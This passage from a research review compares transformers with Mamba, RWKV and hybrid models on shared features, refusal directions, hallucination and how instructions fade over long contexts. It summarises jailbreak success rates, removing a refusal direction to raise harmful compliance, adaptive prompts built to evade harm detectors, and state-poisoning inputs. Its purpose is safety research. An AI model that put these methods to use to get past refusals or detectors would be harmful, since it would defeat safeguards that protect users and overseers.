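Paulo and colleagues studied the residual stream as a whole, not the parts of the network that produce it. A probe could succeed on two models that represent the world quite differently, as long as each represents truth somehow. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the representations are alike by comparing Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which were both trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer.

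A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features. Each layer had 24,576 features, and each activation vector had 768 numbers. One feature might respond only to the phrase "more or less", another to the word "in" when it indicates a place.

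For each Pythia feature, the team searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia. These are the average correlations of the best matches.

| What Pythia's features were matched with | Small models | 2.8 billion parameters |
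|---|---|---|
| New autoencoders, same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Another Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

Matching with random features almost never gave an average above 0.196. Most of the small Pythia's features therefore had a recognisable counterpart in Mamba. Over 60% matched a Mamba feature about as well as they matched one in the second Pythia, with the two correlations no more than 0.05 apart.

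This experiment includes a seed baseline, which the comparison of the Falcon models' mistakes lacked. Among the small models, replacing Pythia with another Pythia lowered the average by 0.081, and replacing that second Pythia with Mamba lowered it by only another 0.044. That supports the claim that the dataset is the model. At 2.8 billion parameters, however, the change to the second Pythia lowered the average by 0.031, and the change from there to Mamba lowered it by a further 0.055. The second Pythia at that size was an alternative release, labelled v0, so the 0.031 drop may reflect more than a change of seed.

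The size of the gap also depends on the text used to measure correlations. It was only 0.02 in the first version of the study (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) because the researchers used OpenWebText instead of SlimPajama. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gives it twice as many candidates for the best match and should raise its score. But the gap also includes every difference in how the two groups trained their models, and those differences should lower the score.

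Features that respond to a single word matched best, with correlations close to 1. Features with a more abstract theme mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even between two Pythia models. A feature for deception or for harmful requests would presumably be abstract. Two such features could have the same theme and still respond most strongly to different examples, so a low correlation wouldn't prove that one architecture lacked the concept. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not say that any feature belonged to only one architecture.

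The researchers repeated the search with a small RWKV-4 model and got an average of 0.61. They warn against concluding that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is, since the autoencoders may have worked less well on RWKV.

They also traced how Mamba completes a repeated pair. To complete "Tim Rice … Tim" with "Rice", a transformer uses one attention head to link each word to the one before it and another to find the earlier "Tim" and copy what followed. Mamba does nearly the same with different components. Its short convolution combines "Tim" and "Rice", a layer writes the combination into its state one token later, and Mamba retrieves it at the second "Tim". Replacing the state in layer 17 of 24 with one from a different text sharply lowered the score of the right word, while replacing it in most other layers had little effect. The repeated words were at most 128 tokens apart, which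 fits the evidence that Mamba can look things up in short texts but fails in long ones.

### Two comparisons from autumn 2026

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim, that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a transformer. They compared Mamba-130M with a 70-million-parameter Pythia trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, so the training data match closely but not exactly.

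The alignment figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. For each pair of features, the researchers divided the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate at least one. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35. No feature scored above 0.412, so even in the best pair, only about 41% of the tokens that activated either feature activated both. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the scores, and they had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance, because a quarter of tokens would activate both and three-quarters would activate at least one. Features from a good sparse autoencoder should be active far less often than that, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the overlap is due to chance.

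They also suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting in one feature. This suggestion rests on a single pair of features. Mamba's autoencoder also had only 12,288 features, compared with 32,768 for Pythia's, which could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues' results are much better evidence of similarity.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between Mamba and transformers. The researchers gave five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters the same 160 short texts and recorded, for each text, which other text had the most similar activations. Two models agree on a text if this closest match is the same in both, which would happen by chance 0.6% of the time. At the final layer, pairs of transformers agreed on 39% of texts on average, and pairs that included Mamba on 23%. On a second set of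 texts, the figures were 47% and 31%. Mamba agreed least with OLMo, but still at least 35 times as often as expected by chance.

On both sets of texts, all four pairs that included Mamba agreed less than any pair of transformers. By this measure, Pythia was more like Qwen, a transformer from another company with different training data, than like Mamba. Pythia and Mamba had both trained on the Pile, while most of the models had trained on different data, so the two should have been among the closest pairs if data determined internal similarity.

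That is evidence against the strict claim, but it depends on the measure of similarity. The gap between the two kinds of pair almost vanished three-quarters of the way through the networks. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, Mamba no longer stood out, and the most accurate of the 20 maps was between Mamba and a transformer. Mamba may therefore contain much the same information but arrange it differently. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a text may also have put Mamba at a disadvantage, because in Mamba the last token alone separated the types of text better.

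Models with similar activations did not always give similar answers. Pythia's activations were closer to Qwen's than Mamba's were, but on 24 simple questions Qwen scored 100%, Mamba 92% and Pythia 46%. On 24 questions that required looking up a value in the prompt, Qwen scored 100%, Pythia 54% and Mamba 46%.

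## Refusal of harmful requests in four architecture families

Steering barely affected refusal in the Mamba and BTLM models that Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same chat examples. Models that their developers trained to decline harmful requests are a better test of steering.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in transformers depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the direction as a steering vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds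 that yoga could be dangerous.

All 13 models were transformers, so the direction might have depended on attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked for it in four kinds of network. They studied Falcon-Mamba 7B most thoroughly and used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as their transformers. They also tested RWKV-6 and Zamba2 7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers. They conclude that all these models share one representation of refusal, and that only the location where it can be read differs.

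### Carrying a probe from one model to another

A probe trained on Llama's activations cannot read Falcon-Mamba's directly, because nothing in training makes two models use the same coordinates. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran both models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other:

R = argmin ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

X_s and X_t hold the activations of the source and target models, with one column per prompt. The condition RᵀR = I means R can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it.

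Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The source model puts two harmful prompts at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and two harmless ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so a probe that reads the first number separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. If the target model puts the same four prompts at (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2), the best rotation is a quarter turn. The rotated probe reads the second number, which separates the prompts in the target model.

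The table gives the probes' AUROC scores. For the control, the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, so that the source model's activations came from one prompt and the target's from another.

| Target and test | Target's own probe | Carried-over probe | Mismatched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, prompts matched for wording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Falcon-Mamba, average of eight held-out categories | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
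| Falcon-Mamba, hardest held-out category | 0.78 | 0.75 | |
| RWKV-6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Zamba2 | | 1.00 | 0.52 |

On prompts matched for wording, a probe given only surface features scored 0.54, so the harm probes must have detected something about content. For the held-out tests, the researchers fitted the rotation and both probes on seven categories of prompt and tested them on the eighth. Discrimination was the hardest category. The probes carried over from Llama and from Mistral each beat their mismatched controls in all eight categories.

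Removing the carried-over direction also made the target models comply with harmful requests more often than removing a random direction did, which suggests that the carried-over direction contributes to refusal. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where removing a random direction produced more than half as large an increase, and inconclusive for Zamba2's attention layers.

### What the rotation rules out

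Researchers more often connect two models with a linear map fitted by regression, which can stretch and shear the space. If the source model in the example barely represented harm, with first numbers of 0.01 and −0.01 instead of 2 and −2, such a map could multiply them by 200. The result would look like a shared feature, although the map had created most of it. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the difference would stay tiny.

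Bosco and Srinivasan saw this problem in their own flexible maps. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, but after passing through a flexible map, random directions from the source model had similarities of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction. The map had learned to send much of its input towards the axis that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

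A rotation is therefore better evidence, but it is less restrictive than the word "rigid" suggests, because the researchers first stretched or shrank every coordinate to a common spread. They did this because activations differ in scale between architectures. The direction carried over from Mistral had a similarity of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction with this rescaling, and 0.35 without it.

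A rotation can also turn any single direction onto any other. Harm is the main difference between the two groups of prompts, so the best rotation will tend to align the two models' harm directions even if the models have little else in common. Any two models that clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts would therefore be expected to get near-perfect scores on the easier sets. The mismatched control doesn't rule out this explanation, because random mismatching presumably pairs many harmful prompts with harmless ones, which removes the information needed to align the two directions. A harder control would mismatch prompts only within each group.

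The held-out categories are more informative because the carried-over probe had to work on kinds of harm not used in the fit. Its score fell to 0.75, while that of the target's own probe fell to 0.78, and the two probes' scores correlated at 0.99 across the eight categories. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a map which had merely found the target's own harm direction would not show this pattern. But a probe placed on that direction would probably fail on the same categories as the target's own. Discrimination may also be hard to judge from a short prompt, whatever the model. The result does show that a probe trained on a transformer generalises to new kinds of harm in a Mamba model almost as well as one trained on that model.

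Carrying a direction over from one model to another could help a developer who changes architecture and has few labelled examples for the new model. With equally small sets of labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, a direction carried over from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category, and one fitted from scratch caught 62.8%. Both gave false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. The carried-over direction also benefited from plentiful labels on Llama, so the two methods did not use the same total amount of labelled data.

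### Recognising harm without refusing

A model's activations can differ between harmful and harmless prompts even if the model doesn't refuse the harmful ones. A probe separated the two perfectly in the activations of Codestral Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, but the model had received little safety training and rarely refused. Bosco and Srinivasan could not make it refuse by adding the direction at any strength that left its text coherent.

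They also found that harm was readable before post-training, with AUROC scores from 0.89 to 0.99 across five base Mamba models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters. It seems likely that language models learn from ordinary text to recognise harmful requests, and that post-training then connects this recognition to refusal. If so, the rotation test may mainly measure recognition, and two models could pass it while refusing at very different rates.

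### Where to estimate the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan found that they could estimate a usable refusal direction from a layer's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream. This output comes from the Mamba block in Falcon-Mamba, from attention in a transformer, and from either of the block's two parts in RWKV-6. The direction they estimated from the accumulated residual stream worked much worse.

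The experiment held the strength constant to separate the effect of the direction's source from the effect of where it was added. The table shows how often a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) still succeeded after the direction was added. Without the added direction, jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time on both models.

| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
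|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Accumulated stream | 6% | 23% |
| Accumulated stream | Accumulated stream | 100% | 48% |

Where the direction was added made no clear difference, since the confidence intervals in the first two rows overlap. The last row may overstate the attack's success, because at these strengths a direction from the accumulated stream tends to break the text down into repetition, which the automatic judge counts as a successful attack.

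These results seem to conflict with those of Arditi and colleagues, who took directions from the accumulated stream of transformers and used them to make the models refuse. The strength of the push partly explains the conflict. In a smaller test on Llama, a weak push along a direction from the accumulated stream lowered the success of a jailbreak from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent, but at three times that strength the output was entirely incoherent. Directions from fresh outputs can be used at a wider range of strengths, so fresh outputs are the safer choice, though the direction can also be estimated from the accumulated stream.

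Harmfulness can also be easy to detect in a component that does not control refusal. Mamba's step size Δ_t, which sets how strongly the current token changes the state, distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.95. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced Δ_t with a constant, the model refused 95.8% of harmful prompts, up from 91.7%. They had only 24 answers to compare, but found no sign that refusal depended on Δ_t.

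Attention, the layer that moves information between tokens, may not be very important for refusal even in a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan got an equally usable direction from the output of a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by copying weights from safety-trained transformers into counterparts without that training. They tested two pairs of models, each on 90 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. Copying the feed-forward weights produced 63 refusals in one pair and 42 in the other, while copying the attention weights produced 17 and 5.

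Part of that difference may come from the number of weights, because Llama 3.1 8B has about four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. Still, if refusal depends mostly on parts that transformers, RWKV and most hybrids share, replacing attention should affect refusal less than lookup. Falcon-Mamba fits this explanation less well because it has no separate feed-forward layers. In its blocks, however, the newly written part of the output is a term that passes the current input around the recurrent state, so refusal may not depend on the state there either.

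### Adaptive prompts and the limits of the defence

Bosco and Srinivasan built a defence from these parts. A detector scores each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt as harmful, the system adds the refusal direction while the model answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, as rated by an automatic judge. The last two columns cover one type of jailbreak.

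| Model | Architecture | Plain request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | State-space | 10.5% | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | 26.5% | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 3.0% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Hybrid | 8.9% | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Hybrid | 8.9% | 31.7% | 0.0% |

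The defence worked less well against jailbreaks that had the model play a character. It lowered their success rate from 81.5% to 30.0% on Falcon-Mamba but raised it from 63.5% to 78.0% on Mistral.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to optimise a prompt to evade the detector. This failed on Falcon-Mamba, where the detector flagged all 100 optimised prompts and only 1% of the attacks succeeded, down from 15% without the defence. The same kind of attack made a transformer's detector less effective. A much simpler method, a widely known jailbreak template, reduced the detection rate of RWKV-6's detector from 100% to zero.

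The detectors' performance also depended heavily on how the researchers trained them, so the results don't establish that state-space models are easier to monitor. When trained only on plain prompts, the detectors for both transformers and for Zamba2 flagged every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template. Adding such prompts to the training set corrected this everywhere except at Zamba2's Mamba layers. One or two models per architecture are too few to tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or from one detector.

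Bosco and Srinivasan say the main limit of their defence is that it only matches a simple rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flags a prompt. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, their method refused 46.3% and the fixed rule 47.5%, and both blocked every attack in that comparison. The undefended model already refused 32.5% of those harmless prompts. Because all the protection comes from the detector, the experiment is evidence about the direction but not a reason to deploy this defence.

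### Five developers, five recipes

The main objection to the study is that its models were trained on different recipes. Falcon-Mamba, Llama, Mistral, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 come from different developers, each with its own pretraining mix and post-training. Llama and Falcon-Mamba differ in both data and architecture, so they would be in diagonally opposite cells of the two-by-two experiment. The study shows that models can converge on a similar representation of harm despite both differences, but it cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

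Architecture does not predict refusal rates either. On plain harmful requests, Llama gave unsafe answers 2.5% of the time and Mistral 26.5%, though both are transformers. Falcon-Mamba gave unsafe answers 10.5% of the time, and its successor Falcon3-Mamba gave none. Falcon-Mamba and Mistral were equally vulnerable to the jailbreak, and Llama was far more resistant. Differences in training seem a more plausible explanation than the choice between attention and a recurrent state, but without matched models this is a guess.

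The convergence could still come from the data if the recipes were more alike than their separate origins suggest. Large pretraining sets draw heavily on the public web, where a model can learn which activities people regard as dangerous or criminal. Developers also often train on answers written by other assistants, so several of these models could have learned to refuse from similar texts. Arditi and colleagues could detect refusals in all five of their model families with a single list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", which is a small hint of shared sources. Confirming this would require tracing the refusal examples used to train each model.

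If shared sources explain the result, it supports Betker, because similar data would have produced similar representations in different architectures. But the models might also have converged because any good predictor of human text has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever dataset it learns from. Training two architectures on two sets of refusal examples with different rules about what to refuse would help separate these explanations.

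### IBM's nearly matched pairs

The closest to a matched measurement of refusal comes from IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025. IBM made a transformer and a hybrid at each of three sizes. Each hybrid has 4 attention layers and 28 or 36 Mamba-2 layers. *IBM Granite 4.0* (Soule and Bergmann) reports that all the original Granite 4.0 models share a 22-trillion-token corpus, pretraining methods, post-training regimen and chat template. IBM's *Granite 4.0 Nano* (2025) says the two smaller pairs used the same methods and pipelines.

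The hybrids and transformers are not exactly matched. According to IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base* (2025), the 3-billion-parameter hybrid trained on 17.5 trillion tokens and the transformer on 14.5 trillion. The extra tokens all came in the second of four training stages. The hybrids are also narrower and have no position encoding.

The model cards give scores on two safety tests, SALAD-Bench and AttaQ, made up of harmful or provocative questions. The scores for the largest pair come from IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* card, and the scores for the smaller pairs come from Unsloth's *granite 4.0 350m*, a copy of IBM's card. Neither card explains how the tests are scored, but a higher score presumably means safer answers.

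| Nominal size | SALAD-Bench, transformer | SALAD-Bench, hybrid | AttaQ, transformer | AttaQ, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 97.1 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| 1 billion | 93.4 | 96.4 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
| 3 billion | 97.1 | 96.3 | 86.1 | 84.4 |

The two architectures are within 3 points of each other in every refusal comparison. The same pairs differ much more on other tests. For example, the 3-billion-parameter hybrid leads the transformer by 15.9 points on multilingual math problems. In Olmo 3, changing the reinforcement learning reward moved the unsafe rate by about 45 points with the same architecture. These figures fit the claim that refusal comes mostly from the training data.

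There may still be a small architecture effect. The hybrid scored lower on AttaQ at all three sizes, by 1.6 points on average, but if architecture had no effect, one or the other would still score lower in all three pairs a quarter of the time. The largest gap on SALAD-Bench favours the hybrid, and it seems to come from an unusually low score for the 1-billion-parameter transformer. If the scores are percentages of safe answers, that model gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of the questions and its hybrid counterpart to 3.6%, a large relative difference. IBM reports one score per model, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

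Neither test measures refusal of harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would presumably score very well on both. The tests also provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks, where Bosco and Srinivasan found much larger differences between models than on plain requests. IBM has released the weights of these models, so other researchers could test them for both refusal of harmless requests and resistance to jailbreaks. They could also repeat the rotation test within each pair, which would remove most of the difference in recipes that makes the existing result hard to interpret.

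## Hallucination and forgotten instructions in models with fixed-size memory

Refusal seems to depend little on how a network stores earlier text, but storage has a more obvious way to affect hallucination and instruction-following. A model with a fixed-size memory might lose part of its source text and make claims the text doesn't support. It might also lose a rule it was given long ago. Researchers have measured unsupported claims directly, though mostly in models trained with different recipes. The evidence for forgotten rules is largely inferred from recall tests.

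### Errors of fact and departures from the text

In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) ran 20 hallucination tests on transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids with up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished factuality (whether an answer is true) from faithfulness (whether it sticks to the text or instruction in the prompt). A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful.

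Across all the tests, neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated more often, but their scores did seem to differ on two tests, PopQA and MemoTrap. PopQA tests knowledge of little-known facts. In MemoTrap, a model must give a well-known proverb an unusual ending, and it fails if it gives the familiar one. Higher scores are better on both.

| Transformer and its counterpart | PopQA, transformer | PopQA, counterpart | MemoTrap, transformer | MemoTrap, counterpart |
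|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, Falcon Mamba 7B | 17.5 | 0.7 | 38.9 | 58.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Jamba | 31.9 | 0.4 | 36.1 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 7B, RecurrentGemma 9B | 18.2 | 16.0 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B, Mamba 1.4B | 4.7 | 8.5 | 56.6 | 47.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Mamba 2.8B | 6.0 | 11.9 | 51.0 | 47.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that recurrent and hybrid models miss rare facts but rely less on memorised text and more on the prompt. The first three rows fit this conclusion, but the models in them had different training data. Pythia and Mamba, which both trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, show the opposite pattern. Mamba did better on PopQA at four of the five sizes tested and tied at the other, while Pythia did better on MemoTrap at all five.

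The researchers suggest that 300 billion tokens may be too few for the pattern to emerge. That could explain a missing difference, but it is a less convincing explanation for a reversed one.

The lowest PopQA scores also look like a problem with the test. Falcon Mamba scored 0.7, below the 1.9 of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Yet on TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, Falcon Mamba scored 64.1 against Falcon's 58.7. Jamba similarly scored 0.4 on PopQA and 58.3 on TriviaQA. Both tests require an exact match, but the TriviaQA prompts included eight solved examples. Falcon Mamba and Jamba may have known many of the PopQA answers but given them in a form the scoring did not accept.

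### Model size and instruction tuning

Factuality improved with size in every model family. Huang and colleagues found that faithfulness also improved with size in transformers, but stopped improving early in recurrent and hybrid models. Mamba's average faithfulness score was 34.4 at 130 million parameters and 34.5 at 2.8 billion, while Pythia's rose from 25.1 at 160 million to 35.5 at 2.8 billion. But most of Pythia's rise came between its two smallest models. Pythia scored higher than Mamba at each of the four larger sizes.

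Models with similar averages can also differ in how faithful they are. The smallest Mamba averaged about the same as Llama 2 7B, which scored 35.1. It did much better on MemoTrap (71.6 against 39.2), probably because it had memorised fewer proverbs, but almost completely failed the reading test SQuAD v2 (1.4 against 29.0).

Instruction tuning raised faithfulness in most of the 13 transformers, by up to 13 points, and lowered it in all four recurrent and hybrid models that had tuned versions. This difference is hard to interpret because the developers used different tuning data. Falcon Mamba had already seen some instruction data during pretraining, so tuning had less to add. Jamba's tuned version scored only 0.7 on the instruction-following test IFEval, which again suggests a formatting problem.

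Huang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they replaced a quarter or half of Llama 3 8B's attention layers with Mamba layers. In comparison models, they reset the same share of attention layers instead. They retrained the new and reset layers on SlimPajama, then tuned all four models on the same instructions. The table gives average faithfulness.

| Layers changed | Before tuning | Gain from tuning | After tuning |
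|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter reset | 31.4 | 4.3 | 35.7 |
| A quarter replaced with Mamba | 35.7 | 0.2 | 35.9 |
| Half reset | 30.3 | 4.5 | 34.8 |
| Half replaced with Mamba | 34.3 | 0.1 | 34.5 |

The researchers emphasise that the transformers gained far more from tuning. But the models with Mamba layers started out more faithful, and both kinds ended at almost the same level. In this experiment, architecture affected faithfulness before tuning but had almost no effect on the final result, as Betker would predict. Each model was run only once, so the small remaining differences mean little.

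### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) also used Pythia and Mamba in a better-matched test, reported in *From Architecture to Output*. They first asked the two 2.8-billion-parameter models 200 difficult factual questions without any source text. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. Both scores were so close to zero that the test could hardly have detected a difference.

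They then took 111 better-known facts, such as the capital of Australia, and planted a false version of each in a text of 9 or 31 lines. The prompts included worked examples with the instruction to answer only from the text. The table shows the results for the 31-line texts. Its last two columns cover only facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without a text.

| Pair | Repeats the falsehood, Pythia | Repeats the falsehood, Mamba | Known facts only, Pythia | Known facts only, Mamba |
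|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, Mamba 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 92% | 32% |
| Pythia 1B, Mamba 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 94% | 51% |
| Pythia 1.4B, Mamba 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 97% | 26% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Mamba 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 95% | 75% |

Pythia almost always repeated the falsehood, while Mamba often gave the true answer. The researchers left out a fifth, smaller pair because both of its models often failed to read the planted line.

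Whether Mamba hallucinated less depends on the definition of hallucination. Its answers were more factual but less faithful to the text, which it had been told to use as its only source. An assistant that behaves like this would be harder to mislead with a false document, but it might ignore a correct document that updates what it learned in training.

Mamba's lower loss could explain part of the MemoTrap result, because a model that has learned its training text better should know more proverbs. Mamba 2.8B scored almost the same on MemoTrap as Pythia 6.9B (47.3 and 47.2). Lower loss is a less plausible explanation here, because the gap remained on facts that both models knew, and three Qwen transformers that knew 91 to 108 of the 111 facts repeated the falsehood at least 98.8% of the time.

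Limited memory probably contributes. Mamba 2.8B repeated the falsehood 93.7% of the time when the text had 9 lines and 76.3% when it had 31, and did so least often when the false line was in the middle. Mamba could usually read a planted true fact that it hadn't already learned, but the check at 2.8 billion parameters covered only eight facts. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba may read a line less reliably when it competes with something the model has already learned.

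Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba 1.4B repeated only 26.4% of the falsehoods even in the 9-line texts. The two largest Mamba models also differ by 47 points on the longer texts, more than twice the gap between Pythia and Mamba at 2.8 billion parameters. The direction of the architecture effect is therefore much better established than its size. All these models were base models, and nobody has shown whether the effect persists after instruction tuning.

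### Repeating the training data word for word

If Mamba relies more on what it learned in training, it might also reproduce more of its training text, which matters when that text contains private or copyrighted material. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that research on transformers has linked such memorisation to repeated passages, larger models and longer prompts.

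McGrath's master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Training Data Memorization & Performance for Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), compared how much Pythia and Mamba memorise their training data. One test, a prefix attack, gave the model the start of a training passage and checked how closely its continuation matched the original. The other, a membership test, used the model's output to try to infer whether a passage was in its training data. Mamba showed more memorisation on both.

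The difference in loss complicates this result too. At 1.4 billion parameters, Mamba's loss on the Pile was 0.10 lower than Pythia's. If it were 0.10 lower on every token of a 50-token passage, Mamba would give the passage e^5, or about 150, times the probability that Pythia would. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss would show whether Mamba memorises more than its lower loss implies.

Mamba's memory for the prompt is much weaker than its memory for what it learned in training, because it holds the prompt in its recurrent state and not in its weights. When Jelassi and colleagues tested pretrained models on copying random letters, the largest Mamba did worse than the smallest Pythia.

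### How a rule fades from a recurrent state

Suppose a developer begins a long conversation with a rule, such as "never give out customers' addresses". In a transformer, the keys and values for those words stay in memory unchanged. A recurrent layer has to keep the rule in its state while thousands of later tokens update that state.

In the simplest case, the layer multiplies the old state by a constant λ at each token, so a fraction λ^n of a token's original contribution remains after n more tokens. With λ = 0.999, half remains after about 690 tokens, 37% after 1,000, and 0.005% after 10,000.

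Later text also interferes with what remains. Suppose each later token stores a value as large as the rule's, under a random key of 128 numbers. After 1,000 tokens, a query for the rule would return it at a strength of 0.37, mixed with interference at a strength of about 1.8. Trained networks should learn better keys than random ones, so this estimate exaggerates the problem.

Gates that depend on the current token can slow this decay. If a layer used a gate of 0.999 for one token in ten and 0.99999 for the rest, 34% of the rule would remain after 10,000 tokens. But the decay is still exponential if the product of the gates keeps shrinking at some minimum rate, as *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) points out. A single gate of 0.01 would erase 99% of the contents at once. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports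 that some inputs can disrupt a recurrent state in this general way, and that pure transformers did not show the effect.

*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes Mamba-2's failures on long texts to forgetting too little, so that entries accumulate in memory and interfere with one another. Gated DeltaNet's selective overwriting avoids part of this problem, but a later sentence with a similar key could then replace an earlier instruction.

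How well a model remembers a rule may also depend on the rule's content. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reconstructed input texts from Mamba's state and found that the kinds of information Mamba tends to lose often involve words that were rare in its training data. Mamba might therefore forget a rule that depends on an unusual name more easily than one in common words, but the study did not test rules.

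Attention does not make a rule permanent in practice, because each token competes with all the others for weight. If the rule's score is 7 higher than that of every other token, its weight among n tokens is

e^7 / (e^7 + n − 1)

The attention weight on the rule is 52% with 1,000 tokens and 10% with 10,000. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to length rather than exponentially, and a later query that matches the rule more closely can raise it again. A hybrid's attention layers have the same advantage if they cover the whole text, but sliding-window layers lose direct access to the rule once it leaves the window.

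### Do recurrent models forget more instructions?

Transformers also lose track of instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected that the opening instruction loses influence as the conversation grows, much as it does in the calculation above.

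*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) measured how well models follow instructions in long simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 11% when models had to follow one constraint and by more than 40% with several. These results show that current models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, but don't isolate the effect of architecture.

No published study seems to compare how well a transformer and a recurrent model trained on matched recipes keep to a rule over a long conversation. Even on short instructions, the evidence from Pythia and Mamba conflicts. Mamba scored 2 to 8 points higher than Pythia on IFEval at all five sizes in Huang and colleagues' tests, but McGrath found that Pythia followed instructions better. Neither family had been tuned to follow instructions.

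Matched recall tests provide indirect evidence, much of which favours attention. For example, NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model failed at phone-book lookups that the company's transformer and hybrid models handled easily. Lee and colleagues found that models with similar architectures had more similar scores on recall than on common-sense reasoning. Hybrids that ran Mamba and attention layers one after another recalled more from short texts than hybrids that ran them in parallel, but less from long texts.

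The ranking can reverse when a text is longer than those in training. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) tested models that generate text in blocks by gradually removing noise. The transformer, Mamba and hybrid models all retrieved hidden facts almost perfectly up to the training length of 1,024 tokens. At twice that length, the transformer found 12%, the hybrid 53% and Mamba 76%. At sixteen times the training length, the transformer found none and Mamba 22%. *Retrievit* (2026) trained ordinary models under identical conditions on sequences of up to 100 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000. Hybrids handled the extra length best, and Mamba-2 handled it better than a transformer with rotary position encodings, but only when Mamba-2 had little to remember.

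Following a rule may also be easier than looking up a phone number, because a rule is short and comes first, like the search keys that Mamba handled well in Jelassi and colleagues' tests.

Some rules, such as an instruction to answer in French, leave a reminder in the conversation each time the model follows them. A rule against giving out addresses leaves none until someone asks for an address, which may not happen for 20,000 tokens. If recurrent models do forget instructions more than transformers, the difference would probably show up with rules of this second kind. A test could also ask the model to repeat the rule after breaking it, because a model that can still state the rule has not simply forgotten it.

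## Safety-relevant behaviour when only the data or only the seed changes

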